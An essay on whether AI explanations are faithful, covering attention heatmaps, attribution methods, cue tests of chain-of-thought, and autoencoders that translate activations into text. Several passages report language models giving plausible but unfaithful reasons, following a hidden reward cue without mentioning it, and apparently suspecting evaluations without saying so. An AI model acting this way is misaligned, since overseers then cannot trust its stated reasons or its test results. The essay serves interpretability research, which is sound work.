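Almost anyone can read a film review, unlike a heart recording. If a heatmap marks the word "waste" in a review that a classifier labelled negative, readers see a reason at once, because they would also have counted the word against the film. But the heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier used the word that way, so readers may assume it did and never notice that it relied on something else.

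### The dispute over attention weights

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s read a text in both directions and produced a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word position $t$. An attention component then combined these into a weighted average,

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and the classifier made its decision from $h_\alpha$. Since every word had one weight, researchers drew the weights as heatmaps and read them as measures of importance.

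In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that reading in three experiments. They first compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when a word is left out. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation was about 0.65 for both datasets.

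Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the new ones highlighted "was" and gave the same output. They concluded that a heatmap of either set would be misleading as an explanation of why the classifier chose its label.

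They suspected that the cause was the network mixing information from different words before it applies the weights. Suppose "waste" has influenced every position so strongly that each supports the negative label with a strength of 2. Any weights that add up to 1 then give an average of 2. In such a network, "waste" may be the cause of the decision, but the weight on it is not evidence of that.

There were exceptions, such as a network that recognised diabetes from hospital notes. Changing the weights in that case did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

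Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, bypassing the component that computes the weights, which the network learns together with its other parts. A long film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a decision without being the only one.

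They proposed four tests. The simplest gave every word the same attention weight. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. Attention can hardly explain the decisions of a network that doesn't need it, so they dropped those datasets. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights for those patients less remarkable.

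For the third test, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's outputs while distributing its attention differently. It minimised

$$\text{difference in outputs} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours different attention. This worked. On long film reviews, the second network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the first, with clearly different attention. But the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately.

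In the last test, a simpler classifier processed each word without its neighbours and had to use weights from elsewhere. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
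| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention weights helped a different classifier do the task more than the imitator's weights did on every dataset except anaemia, where the imitator's attention had stayed closer to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter inferred that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. But words can be useful for sorting reviews without being the ones the original network relied on, so the result is better evidence about the task than about the network.

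The exchange settled less than the papers' titles suggest. Both papers found that these networks can reach the same predictions with different attention, so the weights alone can't establish a unique, faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Neither paper tested plausibility, since neither had people judge the heatmaps.

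Later papers found limits in the imitation test too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a network trained to repeat another network's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns, and therefore similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. So the finding that attention is easy to change may depend on the task.

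Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers wanted to use attention to explain models. They argued that methods such as gradients better suit the usual aim, which is to show a developer which words mattered most to a prediction. Those methods at least measure the effect of the input on the output, although they often disagree with one another.

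*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how research has since moved from looking at attention to altering it. Modern language models have many attention heads, each computing its own weights. Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference. This doesn't prove that those heads did nothing, because two heads may do the same job.

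Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to function words and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small language models. This had no effect on the predictions of two models, while a third showed early signs of harm and a fourth had mixed results. They verified the increase only for attention between nearby words, so the experiment is weaker evidence about attention between distant ones. Some researchers still present attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) supports this view by removing the sentences that receive the most attention and checking whether the model's predictions change. The evidence of faithfulness comes from this removal test, which uses attention only to choose the sentences.

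### Where expected and actual reasons coincide

Faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six attribution methods on three tasks: judging whether a film review is favourable, recognising the purpose of a user's request, and identifying the topic of a newsgroup post. They measured faithfulness by replacing words and plausibility by agreement with an "expert" ranking of the words. Shapley values and LIME generally did best on both.

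Lu and Ma used GPT-4 as the expert. They compared its rankings with those of one researcher on two of the tasks and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. They also tested GPT-4's rankings for faithfulness, treating GPT-4 as another attribution method. The table shows comprehensiveness scores on newsgroup posts; higher scores are better.

| Source of the ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
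| Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.13 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 was given only the text and the label, yet its rankings beat four methods that examine the classifier. Presumably the classifiers mostly relied on words that people would also choose. But GPT-4 would have had no basis for ranking the words differently for another classifier that gave the same label, so its success depended on the classifiers relying on such words.

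The evidence of agreement is also weaker than it first appears. Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the two tasks with short texts, but those texts averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would already overlap by about 45% to 54%. Agreement over the full rankings was weak. Shapley values and LIME also had an advantage on the faithfulness tests, because they score words by removing or replacing them, much as the tests do.

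The result is therefore unlikely to extend to flawed classifiers. A faithful explanation of the classifier that associated "Posting" with atheism has to mark that word, but an expert asked to mark signs of atheism would not. Researchers would have to include classifiers with known flaws to find out how often the criteria conflict.

A conflict also appears in other kinds of highlighting without such flaws. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares highlighting single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, such as "Los Angeles County" with "the most populous county in the USA". Pairs of phrases did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between their comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

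*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation across language models between the plausibility of their written explanations, as judged by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score. Larger models tended to write better explanations. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. The correlation also doesn't help a reader choose between two explanations from the same model.

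### Why a language model's reasons sound right

A language model can label a text and then explain the label in words, list the words that mattered, or describe a change that would have altered the label. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, explain why these explanations tend to be convincing. The model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, including people's explanations of their own judgments. Developers then train it on human feedback, which favours answers that people like. It also learns to fit its answer to the question.

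None of this training compares a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. If a model is asked why it labeled "The movie was boring but visually ok" negative, it will probably cite "boring", because a person would. But it could give the same explanation if it had chosen the label for another reason, such as the order of the options in the question. The explanation may be true, but its plausibility is poor evidence that it is.

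Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. This text can influence the answer, since the model generates each new word from the words before it. Writing out the reasoning improves performance on arithmetic and other problems with several steps, so the text must sometimes affect the answer. But it can also justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

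### Testing stated reasons with cues

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Agarwal and colleagues describe a version of this test by Turpin and colleagues, in which the correct option always came first in the example questions. Models then chose the first option more often on new questions and wrote reasons for it, even when it was wrong.

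Agarwal and colleagues describe a model asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that a footballer could well take a throw-in. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the option's letter. One pair of answers could differ by chance, so the test needs many questions.

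The usual score counts only answers that the cue changed:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasons mention the cue}}{\text{all answers changed by the cue}}$$

If a cue changes 40 of 100 answers and the model mentions the cue in 12 of those 40, the mention rate is 30%. The other 60 answers can't be used to judge faithfulness, because the cue may have had no effect on them.

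Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without the note, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

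*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the objection that a mention rate may be low because the model has limited room to write, so that an account that leaves out a cue is incomplete rather than false. That is a fair defence of a short explanation that omits a minor influence. It doesn't account for the David Silva example, where the model cited facts about football to support two opposite answers.

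Cue tests also cover only the cues that researchers think of. Other tests alter the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut it short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not depended on the text, although it might instead have corrected an inserted mistake. A newer approach makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning. Critics found that unlearning irrelevant material can also change the test's score substantially.

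Zaman and Srivastava's comparison had already shown that several such tests are unreliable. The thesis adds that training a model to do better on one test does not consistently improve its results on others. A developer could therefore train a model to mention familiar cues more often without making its explanations more faithful in general.

### Translating internal activity into text

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to read them from its internal activity. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two further language models. One, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, measured by

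$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be readable. The verbalizer writes readable English because it first learned from summaries by another Claude model, and a penalty keeps it close to that style. As training continued, the texts became more informative about the activation but worse written. Rewriting them to be more coherent made recovery of the activation less accurate, partly because it removed contradictory claims.

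The verbalizer's texts have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts referred to Russian long before the reply began, so the developers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The texts also contain false statements, such as references to sources that do not appear in the input. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several words are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less cautiously and describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts".

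In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argued that a text can allow an activation to be reconstructed without explaining it, because the text only needs to identify the activation and can do so while misdescribing its role. In the paper's hypothetical example, a text describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough for reconstruction. If the second part instead described the model as estimating the reader's social class, the score might hardly change, even though the explanation would be quite different.

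Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the claims were all about the input, such as its topic, and the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. The result doesn't show that reconstruction can detect a false claim about what an activation does.

As the October paper acknowledges, the developers test the verbalizer's texts by intervention as well as by reconstruction. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, converted the change back into an activation, and added it to the model's own. Odd answers became more common. In another experiment, they edited the texts to change a planned rhyme with "rabbit" to one with "mouse", and the model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. These interventions support claims about what the activations do. According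 to the October paper, however, they don't show that an activation is a "belief" about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could have the same effect.

This matters most when researchers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its own writing. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. However, an activation that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would show the same pattern. A realistic prompt that openly announces a test could help distinguish the two.

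The October paper contends that independent checks are missing for hidden aims and deception, the cases where developers most want explanations. But it also proposes a check that could work in these cases. Researchers would edit the part of the text that describes an activation's role, convert the edit into a change in the activation, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the text predicts. They would not need to know beforehand what the model believes. Until a claim has passed such a check, the paper recommends labelling it as a hypothesis and keeping it separate from the part of the text that only identifies the activation.
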